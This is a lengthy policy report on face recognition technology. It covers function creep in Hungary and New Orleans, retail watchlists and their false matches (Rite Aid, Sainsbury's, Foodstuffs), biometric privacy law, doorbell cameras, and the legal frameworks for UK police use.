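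The last change covered every petty offence, so it applied well beyond Pride. Walker describes the technology as live face recognition, but it is unclear where the matching would run, or whether police would more often have searched recorded footage after the march.

The Hungarian government told Walker that the law was compatible with European standards because a human would still make the decisions. It also said that under Hungary's constitution, children's rights take precedence over all other fundamental rights. Human review can correct a mistaken match, but it does not protect a marcher whom the software identifies correctly. Civil-society groups also argued that the law breached the EU's AI Act.

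Police banned the Budapest Pride march in June 2025, but it went ahead and was the largest the city had ever held. The organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people took part (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). Police later announced that they would not act against participants. The government attributed the decision to contradictory statements from the organisers and to legal uncertainty created by the city council's involvement.

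The threat of face recognition may still have deterred some people, despite the turnout. The ban turned the march into a protest against the government and probably attracted many people who would otherwise have stayed away. In a crowd that size, nobody would have noticed if a teacher or civil servant had stayed at home for fear of being identified.

The ban then lost its legal basis. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the relevant part of the child protection law was contrary to EU law. Orbán lost an election in the same month. Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026) reports that on 4 June prosecutors dropped charges against a mayor and an activist who had helped to organise the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs. According to Benics (2026), in *Vége a Budapest Pride-ügynek, ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben*, they did so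 because organising the event was no longer a crime, as the provision behind the ban conflicted with EU law.

*Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march* (Lavers, 2026) reports that the new government allowed the 2026 march without restrictions and that tens of thousands took part. But the 2025 amendments were still in force. Before the march, six organisations asked the government and parliament to repeal them, in a statement that appears in HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). The organisations wanted the face recognition law restored to its earlier form, followed by a public consultation on how serious an offence should be before police may use the technology.

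On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) calls this the first significant reversal of Orbán's restrictions on LGBT people. It is unclear whether parliament has also repealed the face recognition amendment, which is in a separate law. If it has not, people can march freely at Pride, but the police can still use face recognition for any other petty offence.

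### When a new use is legitimate

Some new uses are legitimate. If a confused elderly man goes missing, it would be absurd to refuse to search for him with a town's cameras just because the council bought them to stop vandalism. Sampson expects that the police will one day have to explain why they did not use face recognition when it could have helped to prevent or solve a crime. He has in mind cases like the New Orleans jail escape. Installing a separate camera system for each purpose would also be wasteful and would put even more cameras on the street.

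Elected bodies can also change their minds for good reasons. A council that once ruled out live face recognition may reconsider after the technology becomes more accurate. If it debates the change openly and the courts accept it, the council has not deceived the opponents who lost the debate.

Three questions help distinguish such a decision from function creep: who made it, whether the public knew before the new use began, and what evidence supported that particular use. The table applies them to the main cases.

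| New use | Who decided | Did the public know beforehand? | Evidence for the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on council cameras in Preston and North Tyneside | The councils | No consultation; North Tyneside announced the cameras | General aims, such as reducing anti-social behaviour |
| Live alerts to New Orleans police | Project NOLA and individual officers | Many people learned of it only in 2025 | Individual successes |
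| Face recognition for petty offences in Hungary | Parliament | Yes, but parliament acted quickly | An appeal to child protection |

The New Orleans alerts do worst on the first question. Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because the hosts can unplug their cameras if they stop trusting him. That gives control to the bar owner with a camera above the door, but not to the people walking past it. A visitor from Houston told NPR that the city could at least say that people had voted for it, which a non-profit cannot do.

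A new use can also be harder to reject once it has begun. In New Orleans, police used face recognition for years before the council first allowed it in 2022, and they received live alerts for at least two years before the council considered allowing those. By then, supporters could cite successful arrests, and opponents were asking the city to give up something it already had.

Individual successes are also weak evidence. Finding two escapees in ten minutes is impressive, but it does not show how often the system finds dangerous people, how many people it wrongly flags, or what an ordinary appeal to the public would have achieved. Kirkpatrick's review could supply some of those figures. Lagarde told NPR that he planned a website listing the number of face recognition requests and the agencies that made them. The public would also need to know the outcomes of those requests to judge the system's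 value.

Hungary does fairly well on the first two questions, since an elected parliament changed the law in public. The new law still threatened people taking part in a peaceful march, so a majority vote cannot be the only requirement. The new use also has to respect rights that a majority may not remove, and be proportionate to the offence. An operator could seriously argue that identifying every face in a crowd is proportionate when the aim is to find an escaped murderer. It would need a far better reason than the Hungarian government gave to do the same in order to fine people for marching.

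### Controls that stop each change

Councils can best prevent a function from being switched on later by not buying it. A council that needs only ordinary video can order cameras without face recognition software, or have the supplier disable it so that council staff cannot enable it themselves. A written promise to leave the setting off is much weaker, because staff could break it with a few clicks and leave no visible trace. Councils could also publish the number of cameras with each function enabled, which would have prevented the contradictory answers from Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire.

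Purpose limits work best against the growth of watchlists. The operator defines the permitted categories in advance, and the software rejects any entry that lacks a permitted category or the name of the person who approved it. "Missing and at risk" or "wanted on a warrant" would be clear enough to check, but "suspicious" would not. At Project NOLA, a rule requiring a warrant or police case number for every entry would have removed the people Lagarde tracks on his own initiative. Some of them may be dangerous, which is a drawback of the rule, but the police could still open an investigation and ask for them to be listed.

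Access logs can reveal new users. If a system records every alert, who received it and what they did next, a police chief can find out in minutes how many officers use it. A log could also have shown who passed the homicide footage to the television company. Lagarde already asks for a case number with each police request for face recognition, to confirm that there is a real investigation. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover the tips Project NOLA sends without a request, which the log would also have to include.

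A log reveals misuse only if someone outside the organisation reads it. In August 2026 the New Orleans council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drone flights, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The council could require similar reports on every face match the police receive, whoever owns the camera. In Preston, where Lancashire Police can watch the council's live feeds during an investigation, a report could list each time they did so and why.

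None of these controls would have prevented the Hungarian change, because a parliament can amend the purpose limits it has enacted. Courts can block a law that violates fundamental rights, but here the ruling came ten months after the march the police had banned.

With a one-year expiry date, the face recognition amendment of March 2025 would have lapsed in March 2026, before the election and the court ruling. Orbán's majority could have renewed it, but would have had to defend it in another public debate, after police had declined to take action against any marcher. Expiry dates also suit smaller decisions. A person's entry on Preston's town hall watchlist could end on the same day as the ban, and an outside agency's access could end every six months unless the operator publishes a reason to renew it.

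## Face recognition by shops, landlords and households

A shop can add a customer to its watchlist because a security guard thinks she stole something, whereas a police watchlist usually starts with a warrant, a court order or an arrest photograph. The customer may learn she is on the shop's list only when staff ask her to leave.

Most of the evidence comes from four retailers: the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the British supermarket Sainsbury's, the New Zealand supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island and the Australian hardware chain Bunnings. It is unclear whether their systems matched faces on the cameras themselves, on a computer in the store or in a data centre.

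### Who goes on the list

The most detailed account of a private watchlist comes from a lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, brought against Rite Aid in December 2023 over the company's use of face recognition between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid store employees added people to the company's face recognition list if they believed those people had committed or attempted a crime in a store, and that other entries came from police notices. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. By July 2020, most entries had no name attached. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely, so someone added on a guard's suspicion in 2013 could still trigger an alert in 2020.

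Even accurate face recognition can lead to a false accusation if the watchlist entry is wrong. In April 2025, a B&M discount store in Cardiff told 66-year-old Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), CCTV confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit. Facewatch, the system's supplier, blamed human error. If its cameras recognised Long when he came back, they correctly matched him to a false accusation.

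Retailers also have to decide which shops share a watchlist entry. Rite Aid's system compared customers in Los Angeles with people whom staff had listed in New York. If 200 stores pool lists of equal length, each gets about 200 times as many false alerts. Sharing is much easier to justify between neighbouring shops that the same thief might visit in an afternoon than across a continent.

### False matches at Rite Aid

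Rite Aid's own rules required pictures with even lighting, a neutral expression and a face turned squarely to the camera. But staff took many of the pictures from CCTV or with their phones, and some photographed a driving licence or a video screen. One employee told the supplier that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. Many of the incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst.

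A single bad picture could affect shoppers across the country. Rite Aid staff in the Bronx added one to the database in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 per cent of the company's total in that period. More than 99 per cent of the alerts from this picture were in or near Los Angeles. Another entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores.

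The number of false matches is unknown because Rite Aid didn't require staff to check customers' identities and staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Even so, staff marked thousands of alerts as wrong. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after another alert for the same watchlist entry, and from a store so far away, that one person could not plausibly have triggered both.

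According to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't test the software before using it, and its first supplier stated in the contract that it did not guarantee the software's accuracy. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that barely passed the threshold.

Rite Aid's choice of stores added to the inequality. About 80 per cent of all its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. By these figures, a store in one of those other areas was about six times as likely to have face recognition. Rite Aid had prioritised "urban" areas and public transport routes, which could produce this pattern even if nobody intended it.

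The software may also have made more mistakes in areas where black or Asian people were the largest group. Alerts there were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This evidence is indirect because Rite Aid recorded so few outcomes. In one case the system matched a black woman to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake.

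### What staff do after an alert

Most Rite Aid entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". Employees were supposed to call out the listed person's name, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Some entries had no name, but employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave anyway.

Staff also went further than their instructions. When their instructions after an alert were only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing. Employees may have been more likely to log ejections than observations, so the true proportion is uncertain. After one false match, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distressed.

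Sainsbury's says that a trained manager reviews every Facewatch match. On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-service checkout in its East Dulwich store in south London, and was waiting for staff to approve his alcohol purchase. Two managers told him that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. Arnold called the encounter a "terrifying glimpse of the future", according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*.

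Sainsbury's apologised the next day and had the system suspended in that store while it investigated. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that Arnold received a £150 voucher, which he gave to a food bank.

Both companies blamed the staff. Facewatch said the system had sent a correct alert, while Arnold said a member of staff had told him the AI had identified him. Both accounts could be true if the system recognised somebody else and the managers mistook Arnold for that person. Staff at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle had already made a similar error when they ejected a customer, Warren Rajah, after an alert about another man. An independent reviewer could check the explanation for the Dulwich incident by comparing the saved alert with footage of the checkout.

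Even when the software recognises the right person, it can lead staff to eject the wrong one. An alert at the entrance gives them a face to look for, but the person may be several aisles away by the time staff start looking. Without the alert, the managers would probably have had no reason to approach Arnold.

Sainsbury's says the system is 99.98 per cent accurate, but it is unclear what this figure measures. If 99.98 per cent of alerts show the right person, one alert in 5,000 is wrong. If 99.98 per cent of customers pass without a false alert, a store with 5,000 customers a day gets about one false alert each day. Either way, the figure leaves out Arnold and Rajah because the companies don't count their cases as software errors, although shoppers need to know how often staff approach the wrong person, whatever the cause.

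In Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury’s pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (2026), the group's director, Silkie Carlo, calls such errors "inevitable" when a national retailer checks so many people. Sainsbury's already had live facial recognition in 55 stores and had announced plans to add it to up to 150 more before Christmas. If each store makes errors at the same rate, the full expansion would nearly quadruple the total number of errors.

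### Clearing your name

Because of someone else's mistake, Rajah had to send the face recognition company Facewatch a photograph of himself and a picture of his passport to establish that he was not on its list. Without this check, a stalker could send in a woman's photograph and learn which shops she had visited. Newswav reports that the data sent for such a request is deleted once the person has proved their identity.

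His request could show only that the list had no entry for him, not why three employees had surrounded him, because Sainsbury's held that information. A customer in this position may have to ask the supplier about the list and the shop about its staff, and each can refer him to the other. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman who was ordered out of a Budgens shop by staff who accused her of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months.

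Someone who is on a watchlist by mistake can use British and European data protection law to ask for a copy of the entry and have it corrected. Proving the mistake is difficult because shops commonly delete ordinary CCTV after about a month, while a watchlist entry may last much longer. Long learned of the accusation three weeks after buying the cat treats, when the footage still existed. If he had learned of it after six months, the footage might have been gone, leaving him with only his word as evidence.

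The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid addressed this problem. It banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid used another biometric security system, it would have to notify people in writing when it added them to the system and when it acted against them, investigate complaints and reply in writing, and delete biometric information within five years. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so these terms are now useful mainly as a model for other retailers.

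Early notice would help innocent people most, because they could object while they still had a receipt. But shops often don't know a suspect's name or address, so they may have to give the notice when the person next comes in. Staff could hand over a card with the date of the alleged incident, the date the entry expires and the address for an appeal. The shop would have to keep the original footage as long as the entry for an appeal to be of much use.

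### Retailers' case and the New Zealand trial

Shops use face recognition because ordinary security often fails to stop repeat offenders. A ban is hard to enforce if the guard on duty has never seen the banned person, and an employee who recognises a violent customer at the till has little time to get help. The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, estimated more than 2,000 incidents of violence and abuse against shop workers every day in 2023/24.

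Sainsbury's says its trials brought a 46 per cent reduction in theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour, and that 92 per cent of identified offenders did not return. Retail Gazette gives no comparison with similar shops that lacked the system, and the Croydon crime figures have the same weakness. The 92 per cent is probably too high, because offenders the cameras miss on a later visit are counted as not returning. Some offenders would have stayed away without the cameras.

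Foodstuffs North Island ran a much better test. It used face recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner held an inquiry into the trial. Each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it with the others. Two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted. Evaluators compared the stores with 25 others without the technology.

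Face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by an estimated 16 per cent. This is far less than Sainsbury's 46 per cent, but more credible because the trial included comparison stores. The estimate is still uncertain because staff in the trial stores knew about the cameras. They may have reported incidents more carefully, which would hide some of the reduction, or responded to trouble with more confidence, which would add to it.

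The table gives the main counts from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), with rates calculated from them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeats | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Matches that staff confirmed | 1,208 |
| Alerts without a confirmed match | 534, or 31% |
| Scans per alert without a confirmed match | about 423,000 |
| Average time between alerts in one store | about 3 days |

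The system often scanned the same shopper several times in one visit, so the rate of one unconfirmed alert per 423,000 scans is lower than the rate per visit. Scans averaged more than 42,000 per store per day, far more than the number of customers in a typical supermarket. If each visit produced ten scans, there was one unconfirmed alert for about every 42,000 visits. Sagen criticised the system's accuracy in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties.

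Careful staff should reject a match when they are unsure, so some of the 534 alerts they rejected may have been correct, and the software was not necessarily wrong 31 per cent of the time. The human check was still important, because if staff had acted on every alert, as many at Rite Aid seem to have done, they might have confronted hundreds of innocent people.

Despite the check, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua wrongly identified a Māori woman as a banned shoplifter in April 2024, which Foodstuffs blamed on human error. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that questions remain about bias and the effects on Māori and Pacific people. The trial produced too few alerts to settle those questions, even if it had recorded every customer's ethnicity.

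The Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, despite a high level of intrusion, and that it had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. The trade association Retail NZ welcomed the decision as showing that shops could use the technology responsibly, according to Scoop's *Report Confirms Facial Recognition Can Be Used Responsibly To Reduce Retail Crime*. But Webster approved a system with short local lists and two human checks, so a retailer that used a national list and had one busy guard check the matches could not rely on his finding.

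### Whether the law counts a scan that lasts milliseconds

In the New Zealand trial, the system deleted 99.999 per cent of scanned faces within a minute. Some retailers have argued that privacy law should not apply to scans that they delete very quickly.

Bunnings used face recognition in 63 Australian stores between 2018 and 2021. The system deleted the faces of people who matched nobody after an average of about four milliseconds, and Bunnings argued that it had not "collected" their information. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, rejected this argument in November 2024 because the system had to capture a face and turn it into data before it could compare it with anything. She also found that Bunnings needed its customers' consent and had not properly told them about the system.

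In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal agreed that even such a brief capture counted as collection, but it overturned the finding on consent. Australian law allows an organisation to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with serious threats or unlawful activity. The tribunal accepted that Bunnings met this test because of the violence and theft in its stores. The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not told customers enough.

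Fast deletion therefore didn't exempt Bunnings from the law, but it helped the company show that the intrusion was proportionate. This approach is sensible. If the law ignored a four-millisecond scan, a shop could check every customer against any list, for any reason, and customers who matched nobody would have no legal protection. Counting deletion in retailers' favour also gives them more reason to do it.

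The GDPR, which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, gives special protection to biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone uniquely. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2020 gives the example of a hotel that uses cameras to recognise VIP guests who have agreed to it. The cameras have to make a template of every guest to find the VIPs, so the hotel needs the agreement of all of them. By the same reasoning, a shop that scans every customer to find a thief would be processing the other customers' protected data too, even if it has no interest in who they are.

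Consent is of little use to a shop looking for thieves, because they would refuse. Other customers can't consent freely if the alternative is to go without food. The shop therefore needs another legal ground, and British law provides one for preventing or detecting unlawful acts where there is a substantial public interest. In 2023 Britain's regulator, the ICO, accepted that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose, after the company agreed to changes that included concentrating on repeat offenders and more serious incidents. That decision did not approve every shop's watchlist. The government plans a code for businesses.

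Spain's data protection authority took a stricter view. In 2021 it fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using face recognition to spot people whom courts had banned from its stores. A court ban is a much firmer basis for a watchlist than a guard's suspicion, but the system also scanned everyone else, including children, and the authority found no valid ground for that.

### Illinois and the right to sue

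A customer in Britain or Australia mostly depends on a regulator to act against a shop that scans her face. In Illinois, she can sue the company herself and claim a fixed sum without proving that the scan harmed her.

The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of "face geometry" by private companies and individuals. Before collecting a scan, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data, and may not sell it. A person whose rights the company violates can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are higher, plus legal costs.

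Two rulings by the state's supreme court made the law powerful. In 2019 the court allowed a mother to sue the amusement park company Six Flags over her son's fingerprint without showing harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023, in a case about fingerprint checks at the restaurant chain White Castle, it held that each scan could be a separate violation. White Castle estimated its possible liability at more than $17 billion.

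Lawmakers changed the second rule in 2024 so that repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. A customer negligently scanned 250 times by a shop without a release could previously have claimed up to $250,000, but can now claim $1,000. A shop that scans 10,000 customers this way could still face claims totaling $10 million.

Fixed damages make it practical to sue over a momentary scan, which rarely causes a loss large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. But the law has no general exception for shop security, and retailers can hardly get a written release from everyone who walks in, so it comes close to banning live watchlists in shops, including careful ones like Foodstuffs's. People in most other American states have no equivalent right. The FTC could act against Rite Aid, but it did so more than three years after the company had stopped using the technology,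 and the settlement gave the wrongly accused customers no right to compensation.

### Landlords

Unlike a shop's watchlist, a face recognition system at the entrance to a block of flats usually holds the faces of people who may come in. A missed match is therefore the more serious error, because it can lock a tenant out of her home.

In 2018 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of more than 700 flats in Brooklyn, applied to replace the entry system with face recognition. Tenants organised against the plan, partly because they feared the landlord would track their comings and goings. The landlord dropped it in 2019. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring landlords to get a tenant's consent before collecting data for an electronic entry system, and to delete most entry records within 90 days.

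A tenant's consent to face recognition means more than a shopper's, but only if the tenant can refuse and still enter the building. A landlord can give tenants that choice by offering an ordinary key. Visitors still can't opt out if the camera scans everyone who approaches, and a log of one tenant's regular visitors could reveal an affair, a carer or a subtenant.

### Doorbells that name visitors

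Household cameras can now announce who is at the door. The owner labels a face once, perhaps as "Mum" or "dog walker", and the camera uses that name when it recognises the face again. This helps people check that a child is home from school, and helps blind people know who is knocking.

Home camera systems match faces either in the company's cloud or on a device in the home. Amazon's Ring, which introduced its Familiar Faces function in the United States in December 2025, uses the cloud. At launch, owners could label up to 50 people, and Ring said it would delete unlabelled faces after 30 days. Apple's system analyses video on a device in the home, such as an Apple TV. Eufy, another camera brand, sells a base station that recognises faces locally.

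Buyers can't easily check a company's promise to store images locally. In 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore found that a Eufy doorbell was sending pictures of visitors' faces to the cloud, although the company advertised local storage and he had not turned on cloud storage. The face recognition itself may still have been local. Eufy said it needed the pictures for phone notifications and later changed its explanations to customers.

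A delivery driver who visits 150 houses a day hasn't agreed to be recorded by any of their cameras. He might not mind one household recognising him, but if many of the cameras send their data to the same company, that company could in principle combine the sightings into a record of his day. This is much harder if each household's system keeps its data locally, although each household can still log when he came.

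The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. That exception covers a camera pointed at the owner's hallway, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that it did not cover a Czech man's home camera that also filmed the street and the house opposite. If a doorbell camera films beyond the owner's property, the owner may have the same kind of legal duties as a shop owner. If it also makes face templates, the owner needs a special legal ground for using biometric data, and it is hard to see which ground would cover a passer-by who has not agreed.

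Few households are likely to know this, and regulators have little capacity to inspect doorbells. Neighbours can go to court instead. In 2021 a county court judge in Oxford ruled for a woman whose neighbour had installed several cameras, including a Ring doorbell. The judge found that the neighbour had harassed her and breached data protection law, and especially criticised microphones that could pick up conversations well beyond the neighbour's property. The case did not involve face recognition, and few people would want to sue a neighbour over a camera setting they can't see.

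Manufacturers can do more than individual owners to protect people at the door. Ring did not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois when it launched, and Google has long disabled the equivalent feature on its Nest cameras there. The threat of lawsuits from people at the door thus protected them before any camera scanned their faces. Elsewhere, a manufacturer could limit recognition to people who have accepted an invitation on their own phones, and have the camera discard every other face template immediately. The camera would still scan a delivery driver's face, but it would keep no template that could link one delivery to the next.

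## Laws on use by police and public bodies

Police forces and councils are usually subject to different rules from private companies. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, lets a shopper sue over a single face scan but does not cover state and local government. In England and Wales, police forces write most of the detailed rules themselves, within general human rights and data protection law. The European Union bans live identification by the police in public places, with exceptions that need approval from a judge or an independent authority. The United States has no federal statute on face recognition, so the rules for police depend on the city and state.

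### Bridges and the scan that leaves no record

In December 2017 and March 2018, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed South Wales Police cameras in Cardiff that compared faces with a watchlist. He was not on the list, and the system almost immediately deleted the face templates of people who did not match. Bridges sued the force in the first British test case on live face recognition.

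In 2019 the High Court held that scanning Ed Bridges's face interfered with his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even though his data was deleted, because the software has to capture a face and extract biometric data before it can tell whether the person is on the watchlist. The court also held that the police were processing sensitive data about everyone they scanned, which the law allows only where strictly necessary. The Court of Appeal left both findings in place in August 2020. A camera that matches faces on its own chip and deletes them within milliseconds is therefore not exempt, although quick deletion makes the interference easier to justify.

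Bridges won his appeal mainly because the force's rules left too much to individual officers. Officers could add anyone they wanted intelligence about to the watchlist, and the policy did not limit where they could put the cameras. The court also faulted the force's privacy assessment and its failure to check whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The supplier had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this did not excuse a public body from checking for bias. British forces therefore now have a legal reason to commission independent tests like those of the National Physical Laboratory.

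He lost on proportionality because the court considered the effect on him very small and refused to add up the effects on everyone else in the crowd. That reasoning fits his complaint, which concerned two scans, but it is harder to apply to a woman whom a fixed camera scans 250 times in six months, because all of those effects fall on her.

### Thompson and Carlo

The Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 contains the kind of detail that South Wales lacked. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after the software matched him to his brother, challenged it together with Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. Two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the official summary of the judgment, lists the three situations in which the policy allows live face recognition:

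- Use Case A: crime hotspots, and hotspots for missing people
- Use Case B: protective security operations, including major events and critical national infrastructure
- Use Case C: specific intelligence that a sought person is likely to be at a particular place

The challengers argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the technology. They did not dispute that the police have the power to use it. Such a power can be broad, but human rights law requires the rules on it to be accessible, foreseeable in their effect and strong enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

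The judges thought the policy passed because its limits apply together. A deployment must fit one of the use cases, the watchlist must meet set criteria, the location must qualify, and senior officers must authorise the operation. Those officers must also assess whether the deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from a lawful protest.

Much of the argument was about hotspots, which the policy lets the police identify partly from "operational experience". The challengers considered that phrase too vague. The court read it as the experience of the whole force, used alongside crime data and intelligence, and called the process "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of a single officer. It also rejected the claim that the policy allows cameras wherever there are crowds, since some quiet places qualify as hotspots and many busy ones do not.

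Big Brother Watch maintains that the definition covers the vast majority of London, and commissioned expert evidence to show it. The court refused to admit that evidence because it concerned the technology's reach and effectiveness, not the lawfulness of the policy. The distinction makes sense, since people can foresee the effect of a clear rule even if it covers most of a city. But it also makes the judgment poor evidence that the policy limits use of the cameras much in practice.

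The challengers also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or rely on the equality duty that had helped Bridges, and they accepted deployments at major public events. So the court did not decide whether the arrests justify scanning 4.2 million faces (Big Brother Watch's figure for 2025), or whether the force had done enough about an imbalance like the one in which eight of ten false alerts involved black people. The judges said only that the discrimination concerns, as presented, did not persuade them that the policy was unlawful.

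They also held that live face recognition is not materially more intrusive than it was at the time of Bridges. This is reasonable for one pass of one van, but less convincing for London as a whole, where the police scan far more people than South Wales Police did and have started to use fixed cameras. Academics have also criticised the ruling, including Page in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, which discusses the judgment's scope and limitations.

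Thompson is seeking to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for it. It is unclear whether the courts have given him permission. His legal action had already led the Metropolitan Police to pay him a settlement, review its earlier policy and stop listing people merely because they were victims, associates of someone on the list or "at risk of harm". The force made those changes itself and could reverse them, subject to the courts. The policy also binds only the Metropolitan Police, so face recognition vans outside London may operate under different rules.

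### The government's plan for England and Wales

In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which opened in December 2025, ministers described the present legal framework as sufficient for current police use but wanted a specific law to make that use more confident and consistent. One reason is that five bodies share oversight. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* lists them as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the Information Commissioner, the police inspectorate, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the police complaints office. A person with a complaint may not know which to approach.

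The government announced its plan on 4 November 2026. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the Police Reform Bill will contain the new rules, and the government had promised in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme for Parliament, that they would make clear "when use of these technologies can be justified".

The Home Office intends the law to apply to "law enforcement and other public bodies". EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) defines these as bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. The Home Office is itself one such body. In October, The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) described the department's documents on live face recognition for administrative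 immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. This could happen even when the face match is accurate, if a person's record incorrectly shows that she has no right to be in the country.

Police would have to show that their use was intelligence-led and proportionate, and could use the technology only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. This is a looser test than the Metropolitan Police's Use Case C, which requires intelligence that a particular person is *likely* to be at a particular place. In Croydon the police made about one arrest for every 2,700 passes. If wanted people turn up at random at that rate, the chance of at least one appearing in a day is about 84 per cent on a street with 5,000 passers-by and above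 99.9 per cent on a street with 20,000. Officers could therefore meet this condition on many ordinary shopping streets, not only on Oxford Street, which would leave the proportionality requirement as the main limit on use.

As an example of what it might exclude, Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect the police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Shoplifting, missed court dates and breaches of bail are harder cases, and they are much more common reasons for being on a watchlist. The November announcement does not name a minimum offence.

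A new watchdog would take over the existing oversight roles, check compliance and advise ministers. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court for an injunction to stop it using the technology. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has no comparable power. The Information Commissioner can already order a force to stop processing personal data, but only for breaches of data protection law. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, pointed out in *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition* that the legal functions of the Biometrics Commissioner for England and Wales do not include police use of images. Scotland already has a statutory code that covers this use, and the English plan does not extend there.

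Independent testers would also have to check any technology for bias by age, sex and race before the police could rely on it. The rule would need to hold police to the software version and match threshold that were tested, or a force could pass the test at a strict threshold and then use a looser one.

The Home Office also plans to write a statutory code of practice for the police with the watchdog, and a separate code for businesses that use face recognition against crime. Much of the equipment will probably be in place before the law is, because the government has already put £11 million into tripling the number of vans.

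### What the commissioner and campaigners want added

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called the plan an important step in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026). He supported extending it beyond the police. He had also seen police forces run live face recognition in different ways, which a national standard could correct. But he listed large gaps. The government has not explained how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular technology is acceptable, or how it will enforce the code for businesses. It is also unclear which safeguards Parliament will write into the act and which will appear only in the code.

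It matters which rules are in the act and which are in the code, because codes are usually easier to change. If the act required only that use be proportionate and left watchlists to the code, a later government could add new categories of people to the watchlists with much less debate.

Webster also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. An injunction is of little use if nobody discovers the breach.

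Campaigners object to live face recognition scanning everyone who passes, which no code would change. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "an indiscriminate tool" for this reason and said that it treats people as suspects by default, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026*. Chaggar added that "thousands of people" had objected. The Home Office counted 1,849 responses to its consultation, so her figure presumably includes people who objected in other ways.

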